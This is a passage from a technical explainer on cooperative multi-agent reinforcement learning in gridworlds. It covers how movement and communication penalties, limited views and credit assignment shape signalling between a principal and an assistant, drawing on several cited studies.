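The trained principal moved more than it needed to in order to signal whether the first object was good. It walked to a good object and collected it, although a single step towards it would have been enough, and stood still when the object was bad. If both cases are equally likely, taking one step for a good object and none for a bad one would incur an average movement penalty of 0.05 points per episode, but the principal incurred 0.40. A pair that signalled with this minimal movement and missed no good objects would score about 9.95. The trained pair scored 0.66 points less, of which 0.35 came from unnecessary movement and 0.31 from lower object scores.

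### Who pays, and for what

Penalizing only the principal's moves shifts work to the assistant. Penalizing both agents' moves would remove that incentive, because the nearer agent would incur the smaller penalty for collecting. It would also make help much less valuable. In experiment 1B, an agent that knows the target and is penalized 0.4 per move earns about 1.2 points alone. Two such agents could earn at most about twice that, or 2.4 points, assuming the lone principal had learned to play nearly as well as possible. The oracle team earned 4.0 only because its assistant moved without penalty.

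A penalty per time step differs from a movement penalty because it applies even when the agent stands still. In *MarsExplorer* (2021), a robot explores an unknown grid, earning 1 point for each newly discovered cell and losing 0.5 for each time step. According to the paper, the time penalty must stay below 1 so that discovering a cell always matters more than saving a step. The robot could avoid further time penalties by crashing, which ends the episode, but a crash carries a penalty as large as the number of cells in the grid.

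MiniGrid, a suite of gridworlds for single agents, builds the time cost into the reward for success. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the formula:

$$r = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

With a limit of 640 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 18 steps earns 0.975 and one that takes 28 steps earns 0.961. An agent that arrives on the last step still earns 0.1, and one that never arrives earns nothing, so under this formula reaching the goal is always better than not reaching it. A penalty per move does not guarantee this, as the object three moves away in experiment 1B shows.

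A penalty for mistakes, such as the point the shape game deducts for a wrong object, does not apply to correct actions. An agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing or by learning which actions are correct. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to watch someone who knows the correct actions, unless it settles on doing nothing first.

### Penalties that stop exploration

In Goal Cycle, an environment from *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021), agents often do settle for doing nothing. Each agent must repeatedly visit three identical-looking goal tiles on a 13-by-13 grid in a hidden order. It earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each further tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a tile out of order. There is no principal, and every agent works for its own reward.

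After the first tile, a blind guess between the other two has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) = -0.25$$

The guess is still worth making, because three tiles allow only two cycles and one guess shows which is right. An agent that knows the cycle can then earn a point at every tile. But an agent early in training can't yet use what it finds out, so it takes the loss without the later gain. Every agent that trained alone learned to stop after one tile, for a total of 1 point.

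Ndousse and colleagues managed to train experts with a penalty curriculum, starting with a small penalty and raising it during training. In their example, the agent trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5, then continued with a penalty of 1.0. This probably works because a blind guess is worth +0.25 when the penalty is 0.5, so the agent has a reason to keep visiting tiles while it learns how the cycle works. With a penalty of 1.0, a blind guess only breaks even, but by then the agent knows how to use the result.

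A penalty that makes a lone novice stop can lead it to watch others when experts are present. When Ndousse and colleagues trained novices alongside experts, most of the novices that also learned to predict their next observation scored higher than the experts. These novices waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it. Novices without an added prediction or reconstruction task still stopped after one tile, even with experts around. Without the penalty, novices had no incentive to learn from the experts and behaved much like agents that had learned alone.

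Watching the experts also made the novices dependent on them. After long training with experts always present, one novice stopped exploring when they were gone. Switching it to 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent episodes with experts preserved its ability to explore alone and to learn from experts.

Even a tiny movement penalty can keep a single agent from solving a task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested this on MysteryPath, where the agent must find its way along a hidden path. The penalty for each step off the path was 1/128 of a point, in episodes of up to 128 steps. An agent that follows the path never incurs the penalty, so the penalty does not change the best policy. Yet the success rate fell to zero for every type of network tested, because the agents stayed on cells they had already found to be safe until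 time ran out. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, two of the networks recovered to success rates of 55 to 60 per cent. A matched penalty caused no collapse in another environment, which had no safe place to wait.

In the extreme case, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the "inaction trap", agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, and every run ended with zero success. The paper recommends using the outcome reward to train the agent to complete the task and the penalty only to influence how it does so.

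The principal in experiment 1B can also avoid the movement penalty by standing still. It probably didn't settle into doing so because its rewards are so close. Ten objects, half of them targets, are spread over 24 cells, so on average 0.83 targets are next to the principal at the start, each worth +0.6 after a single step. In MysteryPath, the agent has to explore much further before it learns that moving brings more reward than standing still.

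### Giving up a move to communicate

A designer can also penalize communication. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of doing so in mazes on a nine-by-nine grid. One agent, the speaker, sees the whole maze but can't move. The other, the listener, walks through it and sees at most three cells ahead. Both earn 1 point if the listener reaches the target within 100 steps. In the main maze, the shortest route takes nine steps and passes two junctions.

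Without a penalty on messages, the speaker sent one at every step. A fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 per message made successful pairs send fewer, but few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably, because speakers sent few messages early in training, before the pair had worked out what any of them meant. A curriculum that raised the penalty gradually solved that problem, but the pairs then sent almost as many messages as they had without a penalty. The curriculum preserved the behaviour they had already learned, including sending unnecessary messages.

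The best method had no explicit penalty, but the listener received a message only if it asked for one by staying in place for a step. With a partial view, listeners in the main maze asked 2.06 times per episode on average, close to the ideal of once per junction. With no view, they asked 9.76 times, against an ideal of nine. In some other mazes, pairs using this method took slightly longer routes than pairs whose listeners received messages without having to stop.

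The difference comes from when the agents lose reward, not from the size of the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay reduces a successful pair's return by about 0.01 points, the same as the smallest fixed penalty. A pair that never reaches the target has no reward to delay, so asking does not lower its return. But a speaker with a fixed penalty of 0.05 that talks throughout a failed 100-step episode loses 5 points before discounting, five times the reward for success. Forgoing a move therefore becomes a significant penalty only once the agents have learned to succeed. However, the speaker decides whether to communicate under the fixed penalty, while the listener decides when communicating means forgoing a move, so the experiment changes who decides as well as who loses reward.

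Later work still uses penalty curricula for communication. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), two agents share a task reward, and each receives a small penalty for speaking, which increases during training. A separate penalty discourages total silence.

The speaker in Kalinowska and colleagues' mazes has messages used only for communication, but the principal in the shape game must use its moves both to collect objects and to inform the assistant. The review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this double use as a reason why communication through actions often performs worse than explicit messages.

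Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, worked out how much reward an agent must give up to send information this way when the receiver sees only the resulting states. They proved that the achievable communication rate is a concave function of the reward the agent has to maintain, so the first small reduction from the maximum reward increases the rate the most. In a ball-catching game with 27 states, their agent sent one bit every five actions without errors while its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5.

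A four-by-four grid has 20 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, so an agent can send any of 20 messages by its choice of route without incurring any extra movement penalty. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) used this grid to test a method that hides messages in choices between good actions. The agent had eight steps to make the six-move trip. With 128 possible messages, the method remained optimal or nearly so, while an ordinary reinforcement learner got its message across only slightly more than half the time, even with a receiver that interpreted its behaviour perfectly.

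Sokota and colleagues also explain how learners can fail to start communicating. In their example, a sender has one of two equally likely messages and chooses among actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points. The pair earns a further $\zeta$ if the receiver guesses the message correctly. If the sender always takes the 4 and the receiver guesses at random, they earn $4 + \zeta/2$ on average. If the sender uses the 4 for one message and the 3 for the other, they average $3.5 + \zeta$, which is better whenever $\zeta$ is greater than 1. But if the sender first learns to take the 4 every time, its action doesn't depend on the message, so the receiver learns to ignore it. The sender then has no reason to try anything else, and the pair is stuck in what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium.

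Unlike this sender, the principal in experiment 1B can gain from acting on the target even if the assistant ignores it. It gains by stepping onto a nearby square when squares are the target, but not when circles are. Its behaviour therefore depends on the target before the assistant has learned to watch it, which gives the assistant something to learn from. This would no longer be true if the penalty were more than 1 point per move. A move can collect at most one object, so any walk would lose points overall, and a principal whose assistant ignored it would stand still whatever the target was. The team would still benefit from a signal, but the agents would have to find one by chance. Woodward and colleagues never set the penalty above 0.4, so their results do not show where between 0.4 and 1 communication would stop emerging.

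## What does a limited field of view change?

The assistant can learn from the principal's movement or stillness only while the principal is in view. In Experiments 1A and 1B, both agents saw the whole grid. With a narrower view, the assistant may have to use steps to keep the principal in sight. Coming into view can also become a signal.

### What a one-cell window hides

On a five-by-five grid, an agent at the centre with a one-cell view radius sees the middle nine cells but none of the 16 cells in the outer ring. Even if a partner fetches an object from one of the nearest ring cells, two moves from the centre, it leaves the agent's view with the same move that collects the object. An assistant that waits at the centre can therefore see which way the principal sets off, but not what it picks up or walks past on the ring.

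An agent can see the whole ring by visiting the four corners of the middle block, which takes eight of the ten steps in an episode. It sees five ring cells from each corner, and needs two moves to reach the first corner and two more for each of the others. It would then have seen every object on the ring, but would not have learned which class is the target.

The agents can also lose sight of each other after one step. They start in the same cell, and if they move in opposite directions, they end up two cells apart, too far for either to see the other.

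The window limits the principal too. In Woodward and colleagues' encoding, the digits that mark the target belong to the cells that hold objects, so a principal with no object in view probably doesn't know the target yet either. It can find out quickly, because one step from the centre brings three ring cells into view. If ten objects lie at random on the ring, at least one of those three cells holds an object about 96 per cent of the time.

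### Following the principal

Experiment 2 used this arrangement, with one-cell windows, ten objects on the outer ring and no movement penalty. The trained assistant moved with the principal until it saw an action that revealed which class was the target, then left to collect objects on its own. The team averaged 4.7 points, 2.8 from the principal and 1.9 from the assistant. Picking up objects without knowing the target earns nothing on average, so the assistant must usually have worked out the target.

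The pair that saw the whole grid in Experiment 1A scored about the same, 4.6, but the objects' new placement may have offset any loss from seeing less. With all the objects on the ring, an agent walking along it passes many of them without a detour, and two agents can split the work by going round in opposite directions. Woodward and colleagues give no solo or oracle baseline for this layout, so we can't directly measure how much the assistant added.

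The agents tended to make their first move in the same direction in every episode, and this direction differed between training runs. Within a pair, the habit probably helps, because it keeps the agents together before the assistant has seen where the principal is going. But it makes agents from different runs less compatible, because if one has learned to start left and the other to start right, they lose sight of each other on the first step.

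### Asking by coming into view

In Experiment 3, on the small L-shaped grid with one object and one-cell windows, the assistant already knew the target in half the tasks, but the principal could not tell which half. When the assistant lacked the information, the trained pair behaved as follows:

1. The assistant moved to where the principal could see it.
2. The principal moved until it could see the object.
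3. If the object was good, the principal moved one step closer. If it was bad, the principal stayed where it was.
4. The assistant collected the object or left it alone.

Woodward and colleagues describe the first move as a question and the third as an answer. An assistant that already knows about the object has no reason to approach the principal early on, so if it comes into the principal's view then, the principal can infer that it doesn't know. This signal depends on the principal's limited field of view. If the principal could see the whole grid, the assistant would always be visible and would have to ask in some other way.

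If the object is good in half the tasks, a team that always knew the answer and never moved its principal would average 0.5 points. The behaviour above accounts for the trained pair's lower average of 0.4. The principal has to answer in only half the tasks, and it takes two steps if the object is good and one if it is bad. At 0.1 points per step, its average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1\right) = 0.075$$

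That leaves the team 0.425 points. A principal that gave the same answer in every task without being asked would incur twice the penalty, and the team would average 0.35 points. Waiting for the question therefore gains only 0.075 points per episode, but the agents still learned to do it.

The agents' learned behaviour may be quite narrow, even on the eight tasks used for both training and testing. In one episode, the assistant had learned that the object was bad, left it alone and later wandered into the principal's view, but the principal did not respond. Woodward and colleagues conclude that appearing late does not count as a question, so the signal was to appear at the right moment. They suggest starting the agents at different random steps to prevent behaviour that depends on the time step.

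### Four limits on information

A small window is only one reason an agent may lack information. Four limits are worth separating, because each calls for a different response:

| Limit | Example | How the agent can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Small window | A treasure lies beyond the agent's radius | Go and look, then remember |
| Information shown briefly | The grid reveals a location for one step | Remember it |
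| Information that arrives late | The agent sees its position three steps late | Work forward from its own actions |
| Knowledge held by another agent | Only the principal knows the target | Watch that agent, ask it or receive a message |

Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built four grid scenarios that cover all of these except late information. Three of them are mainly about exploring and remembering:

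- **Oracle.** Three corners hold treasures, but only one treasure carries a reward. Visiting the fourth corner, the oracle, reveals the right one for a single step.
- **Gathering.** The agents collect treasures scattered over the grid. Each sees only the cells within its radius, and the environment merges their views into one observation.
- **Escape Room.** The agents have to find several keys and then an exit. Cells that they have explored stay visible.

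### When memory is enough

In all three scenarios, an agent can infer much of what it needs from its past observations. A recurrent network can store this history, but if reward is its only training signal, it has to learn which parts are worth storing. Pritz and Leung instead train a separate model to produce a belief state, which is an estimate of the hidden state along with a measure of its uncertainty.

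The agents first move at random while the environment records the true state. Each agent's model learns from this record to predict the state from $h_i$, the agent's own history of observations and actions. To form a belief, the model generates $m$ predictions $\hat{s}_j$, each with a mean and a variance, and averages them:

$$b(h_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{s}_j$$

The agents then learn to act with a form of Q-learning that takes the current observation and the belief as inputs. At this stage, they no longer have access to the true state.

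In Oracle, the beliefs changed as they should. Before an agent visited the oracle, the average belief was near the midpoint of the three treasure corners. The mean alone would have been misleading, since there is no treasure at the midpoint, but the large variance showed that the location was still unknown. After the visit, the beliefs formed separate groups for the three locations. Memory is useful here only after an agent has visited the oracle, and one visit is enough for both agents because they share an observation.

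Agents with belief states reached higher final returns than two kinds of recurrent agent in all three scenarios. They also learned faster in Oracle and Escape Room, but more slowly in Gathering. Pritz and Leung suggest that this may be because the belief in Gathering has to cover every cell outside the agents' view.

These results average only three training runs per method. The belief method also had an advantage, since its models trained on recordings of the true state and the recurrent agents had none. Some of the gain may come from that information rather than from representing uncertainty.

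### When information arrives late

An agent that sees its position late can sometimes calculate where it is now. In the corridor grid that Sintes and colleagues used, each agent observes its own position, and one of the two agents had a delay of three steps. If that agent last saw itself three steps ago and has since moved right, right and up, it knows where it is as long as nothing blocked those moves. For a delay of $k$ steps, Sintes and colleagues prove that it is enough for the agent to keep

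$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $s_{t-k}$ is the last position it has seen and the rest are the actions it has taken since. With 36 cells, four possible moves and a delay of three steps, there are at most $36 \times 4^3 = 2{,}304$ combinations, few enough for a table of Q-values.

The proof assumes that each agent observes its own local state perfectly and that neither agent affects the other's movements. Collisions break the second assumption because a move fails when the other agent is in the way. The blocked agent's list of actions then no longer determines its position. Its full history would contain more evidence, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

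Sintes and colleagues also prove that an agent whose actions take effect late can choose each action with the same information as one whose observations arrive late, provided both start on equal terms. The two delays add up, so two steps of observation delay and one of action delay are equivalent to three steps of observation delay.

The condition about starting affects returns in practice. On an open seven-by-seven grid without collisions, teams ended training with an average return of −1 if the delayed agent could act from the first step, whichever kind of delay it had. If its actions were delayed and it had to stand still until the first one took effect, the average return was −4. Each step subtracts 1 point and the final step earns 10, so these returns correspond to episodes of 12 and 15 steps, a difference equal to the three steps the agent spent waiting.

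An assistant that sees its principal late has a harder problem because it can reconstruct its own movements from its actions, but has no record of what the principal has done since the last observation. If the principal's next step would reveal which object is the target, the assistant can only wait to see it.

### When another agent has the information

Some missing facts show only in how other agents behave, so an agent can't recover them by remembering what the grid looked like. In HoneyComb, the fourth of Pritz and Leung's scenarios, ten agents start in the middle of a field of hexagonal cells that has rewards at its six corners. Two corners are worth more, and only two of the agents know which. The reward also grows if several agents reach the same corner. All ten can see one another's positions, so the two informed agents could lead the rest.

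The belief method performed poorly here, which Pritz and Leung attribute to training the belief models on random movement. When the informed agents move at random, their paths don't depend on what they know, so a model trained on those paths learns that movement carries no information about the better corners. An assistant in the shape game would have the same problem if it trained its beliefs by watching a principal that moved at random.

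That can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent agents also did badly, and they learned at the same time as the informed agents. The bonus for arriving together may be part of the problem. If the others are likely to ignore an informed agent, it may earn more by joining them at an ordinary corner than by going to a better one alone. The uninformed agents would then gain nothing by following it.

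### Sending plans across a larger grid

Explicit messages are another way for an agent to learn what its partner knows. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) tested such messages with two agents that had to occupy two different goals within 200 steps. Each agent could see objects up to two cells away and kept its last four observations. The team earned 1 point for success, and lost 0.01 for each step and 0.1 when both agents stood on the same goal.

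The first group of agents had no messages. The second could send one bit per step and had to learn what to use it for. The third imagined their next three steps and compressed the result into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. To imagine a step, the network chose an action with its own policy and predicted the internal state that would follow. The success rates were:

| Grid | No messages | Learned one-bit message | Message based on a plan |
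|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Agents could solve this task without messages by exploring, although Hill and colleagues take the failure without messages as a sign that the task requires communication. If a range of two gives a view of five by five cells, one agent can see the entire 10×10 grid in at most 19 moves, and the entire 15×15 grid in at most 50. Each agent could search until it finds a goal its partner hasn't taken, then wait there. With a rule for who leaves when both arrive together, this would work within 200 steps. The agents without messages probably failed because they didn't learn such a strategy.

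Results from a six-by-six grid also suggest a learning problem. Agents with the one-bit message succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time when they could see everything, but only 31.9 per cent of the time with a range of three cells. Yet an agent with a square window of that size could see the whole grid from any of the four central cells, at most four moves away. The bit itself contributed little. Replacing every message with a zero reduced success by 0.8 percentage points with a full view and 1.6 points with a limited one.

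The much higher success rates with plans are harder to interpret. A message of eight symbols can carry 24 bits, so the agents that sent plans had far more capacity than those that sent a single bit. More capacity alone doesn't seem to be enough, because when Hill and colleagues made the learned messages longer or gave the agents more symbols, most versions never got above a 1 per cent success rate. But the agents that sent plans also had a different network. The study didn't test that network with a 24-bit message and no imagined steps, which would show whether the planning itself made the difference.

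Despite its title, the paper does not directly compare plans with percepts either. The one-bit message had no assigned content, and neither system sent a description of what the agent could see. The content of the supposed plans is also uncertain, because Hill and colleagues trained the whole network on the task reward and describe no separate training to make the imagined steps match what happened later. The messages may have conveyed where an agent was going, or something else that helped the team.

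### Signals that a stranger can read

A message or a movement is only useful if the other agent can interpret it. Gessler and colleagues tested this in OvercookedV2 by comparing how well agents cooked with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. A correct dish earned 20 points and a wrong one subtracted 20. The layouts differed in how an agent that couldn't see the recipe might learn about it:

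| Layout (simple version) | Source of information besides private signals | With training partner | With agents from other runs | With agents from other runs, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | A button that reveals the recipe, at a price | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | A signal after each correct delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Demo Cook | The ingredients a partner puts in the pot | 172 | 36 | 112 |

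Agents that had trained together often avoided the button and used a signal that carried no penalty, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. This is the better choice when both agents have learned what the signal means. When agents from different runs were paired, the signal failed, and they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

Gessler and colleagues used "wider training" to try to rule out a simpler explanation, that agents fail with unfamiliar partners because they end up in situations they have never seen. They had different agents play together, saved every tenth state and started later training episodes from those states. Each agent still trained only with its usual partner, so agents from different runs had no chance to agree on signals.

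In the original Overcooked, where every agent can see everything, familiarity with more situations solved much of the problem of playing with agents from other runs. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the average score with those agents rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with their training partners. In Counter Circuit it rose from 59 to 140, still 44 points below the score with training partners. Familiarity with more situations helps less when only one agent can see the recipe, because its partner can recognise an ingredient on the counter without knowing what it indicates about the recipe.

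Gessler and colleagues also tried to prevent private signals by shuffling the ingredients during training, a method called other-play. In the Grounded Coordination layout above, the average score with agents from other runs rose from −55 to 4, but the score with a training partner fell from 154 to 122. Training one agent with a population of partners, including earlier versions of them, gave the best average score with unfamiliar agents, 46, but that agent averaged only 64 with its training partners. Scores with unfamiliar agents in that layout varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of about 50 to 120 points.

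Wider training helped most in Demo Cook. Putting an onion in the pot is both a cooking step and a clue to the recipe, so another agent can interpret it without having learned a private signal. In the shape game, a principal that collects a square gives the same kind of clue if the assistant is close enough to see it.

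## How do the agents learn to cooperate, and why does training fail?

An assistant can learn what a clue means, such as the principal collecting a square, only if the principal already collects the right objects. The principal therefore tends to learn first, and the assistant second. Each also learns from a partner that is still learning, which causes much of the trouble in training.

### Three phases

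In the one-dimensional game, Woodward and colleagues tracked how much reward each agent's actions brought in over 10,000 training updates. The reward due to the principal rose, peaked and then fell, as the pair went through three phases:

1. The principal learned to collect good objects.
2. The agents learned to communicate, and both collected good objects.
3. The assistant took over nearly all the collecting.

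A short calculation shows why this order is to be expected. Suppose the principal collects a good object with probability $g$ and a bad one with probability $b$, and both classes are equally likely to be good. An assistant that sees the principal collect an object should believe with probability $g/(g+b)$ that its class is good. The next object of that class is then worth, on average,

$$\frac{g}{g+b} - \frac{b}{g+b} = \frac{g-b}{g+b}$$

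Early in training, the principal moves at random, so $g = b$ and the assistant gains nothing by watching it, however it interprets what it sees. The principal can still learn, because it sees which objects are good and gains at least 0.6 points from each one after subtracting the penalty for walking to it. Once the principal has learned enough that $g = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, copying it is worth 0.6 points per object, so the assistant can learn to do so.

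As the assistant improves, the principal has less reason to collect objects itself. Each move loses 0.1 points, so taking even an adjacent good object lowers the joint reward once the assistant would fetch it anyway more than 90 per cent of the time. From then on, the principal's moves help only when they inform the assistant, mostly at the start of an episode.

### Two ways to learn from a joint reward

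In Experiments 1 to 3, Woodward and colleagues gave each agent its own recurrent network and trained the two networks at the same time. For agent $i$, the network with weights $\theta^i$ estimates a Q-value from the current observation $o$, the action $a$ and the remembered history $h$. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\left[y_t^i - Q_{\theta^i}(o_t^i, a_t^i, h_t^i)\right]^2$$

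$$y_t^i = r_t + \gamma \max_{a}\, Q_{\theta^i}(o_{t+1}^i, a, h_{t+1}^i)$$

Here $y_t^i$ is the value towards which Q-learning moves the estimate, and $r_t$ is the joint reward.

The difficulty is that $r_t$ includes what the partner earned. Suppose the assistant either stays put or steps onto a wrong object, while the principal either collects a correct object or doesn't. The joint reward for that step is:

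| | Principal collects a correct object | Principal collects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stays put | +1 | 0 |
| Assistant collects a wrong object | 0 | −1 |

The assistant's mistake always lowers the reward by 1 point, but a reward of 0 can result from either the mistake or staying put. The assistant's network does not receive the principal's action or observations as input, so it has to predict the principal's contribution to the reward as well as the assistant's. If the principal collects a point half the time, staying put averages +0.5 and the mistake averages −0.5. The network can learn this difference, but only by averaging over many noisy examples. Working out which agent's action earned a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem.

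For Experiment 4, where the agents see pictures, Woodward and colleagues introduced a "dueling" learner. It estimates one Q-value for the whole team, as a sum of three parts:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = V_\phi(o^P, h^P, o^A, h^A) + A_{\theta^P}(o^P, a^P, h^P) + A_{\theta^A}(o^A, a^A, h^A)$$

Here $P$ stands for the principal and $A$, as a superscript, for the assistant. $V$ is the value of the situation if both agents act as well as possible. Each advantage, $A_{\theta^P}$ or $A_{\theta^A}$, measures how much worse an agent's action is than its best one. There is now a single loss for the team:

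$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[y_t - Q_{\text{team},t}\right]^2, \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a^P,\,a^A} Q_{\text{team},t+1}$$

Setting $V = 1$ and subtracting 1 point for the assistant's mistake and 1 for the principal's failure to collect exactly reproduces all four rewards in the table above. The dueling learner removes the error of making the assistant's advantage predict what the principal earned on that step, because the principal's own advantage accounts for it.

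The sum also lets each agent act using only its own observations and memory. $V$ doesn't depend on the agents' actions, so each agent can pick the action with its highest advantage. $V$ combines both agents' memories, but it is only needed during training.

However, adding the advantages assumes that the agents' current actions affect future reward independently. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in general. It fails, for example, when both agents stand next to the last lemon:

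| | Principal stays put | Principal steps onto the lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stays put | 0 | 1 |
| Assistant steps onto the lemon | 1 | 1 |

No choice of $V$ and advantages fits this table. If all four cases are equally common, the closest fit gives 0.25 when both agents stay, 0.75 when one steps and 1.25 when both step. The learner would therefore overrate sending both agents after the same lemon, when one of them could have used the step for something else.

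### How often training failed

With pictures, most of the independent learner's runs became unstable and fell below 0.1 joint reward before training ended. To compare the learners fairly, Woodward and colleagues gave the independent learner the same network as the dueling one, without the dueling components. They report failure rates of 64 and 75 per cent and mean failure times of 5.6 and 9.7 hours, but don't specify which figures belong to which learner. The 64 per cent and 5.6 hours are probably the dueling learner's, because the preceding sentence in the paper names it first. This reading also fits their remark that the difference saved training time, since runs that fail earlier waste less of it.

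On this reading, the practical gain is larger than one would expect from the failure rates. A researcher using the dueling learner can expect $0.64/0.36 \approx 1.8$ failed runs for each successful one, which waste about 10 hours. With the independent learner, they can expect 3 failed runs and about 29 wasted hours. Still, nearly two-thirds of the dueling runs failed. Woodward and colleagues say that their method addresses only the part of the instability due to unknown actions. The partner's changing behaviour remains a problem.

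### A partner that keeps changing

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a breakfast game that also shows why a changing partner is a problem. One agent chooses the food and the other the drink, and both receive the same reward:

| | Pickles | Cereal |
|---|---|---|
| Vodka | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 0 | 3 |

If the partner picks milk with probability $m$, cereal is worth $3m$ and pickles are worth $1 - m$, so cereal is the better choice only if $m$ is above 25 per cent. An agent that learned its values while the partner mostly chose vodka will prefer pickles, and may keep doing so for a while after the partner has switched to milk. In longer games, a Q-learner builds each estimate partly from its estimate of the next situation, so, as Lyu and colleagues point out, outdated values bias the new ones.

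In the one-dimensional game, the agents' own progress creates this problem. Early in training, a principal that stands still has probably not learned to collect yet. Later, standing still means that the first object is bad. The assistant then has to relearn what the same behaviour means, which gives the principal a reason to change its behaviour again.

Woodward and colleagues reduce the problem somewhat by playing 100 new episodes for every update. The networks therefore never train on games with a much earlier version of the partner, as they might if they reused old episodes. But the Q-values still reflect what the partner used to do.

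### Getting stuck on the wrong solution

Even if both partners settle down, they may settle on a poor combination. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A game can have several, and some may be much worse than others. In the Climb Game, which Lyu and colleagues take from earlier work, two agents each choose A, B or C and share the reward:

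| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. But agents that are still learning choose more or less at random, and against a random partner A is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(11 - 30 + 0) \approx -6.3$$

to either agent. C is worth 3.7 to agent 1 and 1.7 to agent 2, so both drift towards C. For agent 1 to prefer A to C, agent 2 would have to choose A about 65 per cent of the time, if it split its other choices evenly between B and C. Agent 2 has no reason to do that until agent 1 chooses A more often.

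Lyu and colleagues ran two kinds of learner 50 times each, and both kinds converged on both agents choosing C, which gives a reward of 5. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, but the reward would then be −30 whenever agent 1 tried A. If agent 1 splits its departures from C evenly between A and B, switching raises the expected reward only when those departures make up less than 8 per cent of its choices.

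Something similar may explain why the principal in the one-dimensional game walks all the way to the first good object when a single step would be enough. The pair would do better if both agents changed their behavior, but neither gains by changing alone. The principal has no reason to stop early if the assistant waits for the pickup before drawing a conclusion, and the assistant has little reason to react to the first step if the principal always completes the pickup.

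### A cooperation game on a five-by-five grid

Choosing between equilibria is harder when the agents disagree about which is best. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, built a grid in which each agent has its own reward. Both agents start in the upper-left corner and can see everything. The lower-right corner is a cooperation zone for both, and each of the other two corners is a "defection zone" for one agent. An agent that enters its own defection zone has to stay there until the episode ends, after 50 steps. In the cooperation zone, it has to stay for another step with probability 0.7. The agent's reward per step depends on where both agents are:

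| | Other agent in cooperation zone | Other agent in its defection zone | Other agent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cooperation zone | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| In own defection zone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two agents earn the most in total, 4 points per step, if both cooperate and get 2 each. But either agent could then earn 3 by defecting. If one defects, the other does best to cooperate anyway, because it earns 0.5 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, each with one defector and one cooperator. The agents start in identical positions, so nothing determines which one gets the better role.

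Ignoring the time it takes to reach the corners, an agent should defect if it expects the other to cooperate more than a third of the time. If two similar learners both come to expect this, both defect and earn nothing, which gives both a reason to return to cooperating. Zhang and Mazumdar attribute the instability they saw in ten ordinary training runs to the two equilibria. Reward curves differed between those runs and sometimes never settled. Training was also unstable with MAPPO and MADDPG, two widely used multi-agent methods, each run five times.

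Their remedy is to make each agent pessimistic about the other. During training, an agent plays against an imaginary adversary that may shift the other agent's behaviour in whatever direction hurts most. The further it departs from the actual behaviour, the larger the penalty it pays. For a single step, with the usual measure of distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), a reward $r$ that depends on the other agent is then worth

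$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\tau r}\right]$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more pessimism. Suppose the other agent cooperates 95 per cent of the time and otherwise defects. On average, defecting earns 2.85 and cooperating 1.93. With $\tau = 5$, the value Zhang and Mazumdar used, the pessimistic values are about 0.60 and 1.10, so the agent cooperates. All ten runs with pessimistic agents converged faster and more consistently, and the agents learned to cooperate.

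The agents reach mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium of the original game, because training has changed what they optimise. Pessimism favours the safe choice, which in this grid happens to be the one with the highest total reward. In the Climb Game the safe choice is C, so pessimistic agents would have even less reason to try A. The grid result therefore does not show that pessimism helps agents find the better equilibrium. Zhang and Mazumdar's explicit convergence conditions also cover only two combinations of penalty terms, and the grid agents used a third.

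### Does centralised training help?

Methods commonly address these obstacles by letting the agents share information during training that they won't have when they act. The dueling learner does this with $V$. Many other methods use an actor, which is the agent's policy, and a critic, which is a separate network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A decentralised critic takes only one agent's history and action as input, while a centralised critic takes those of all the agents.

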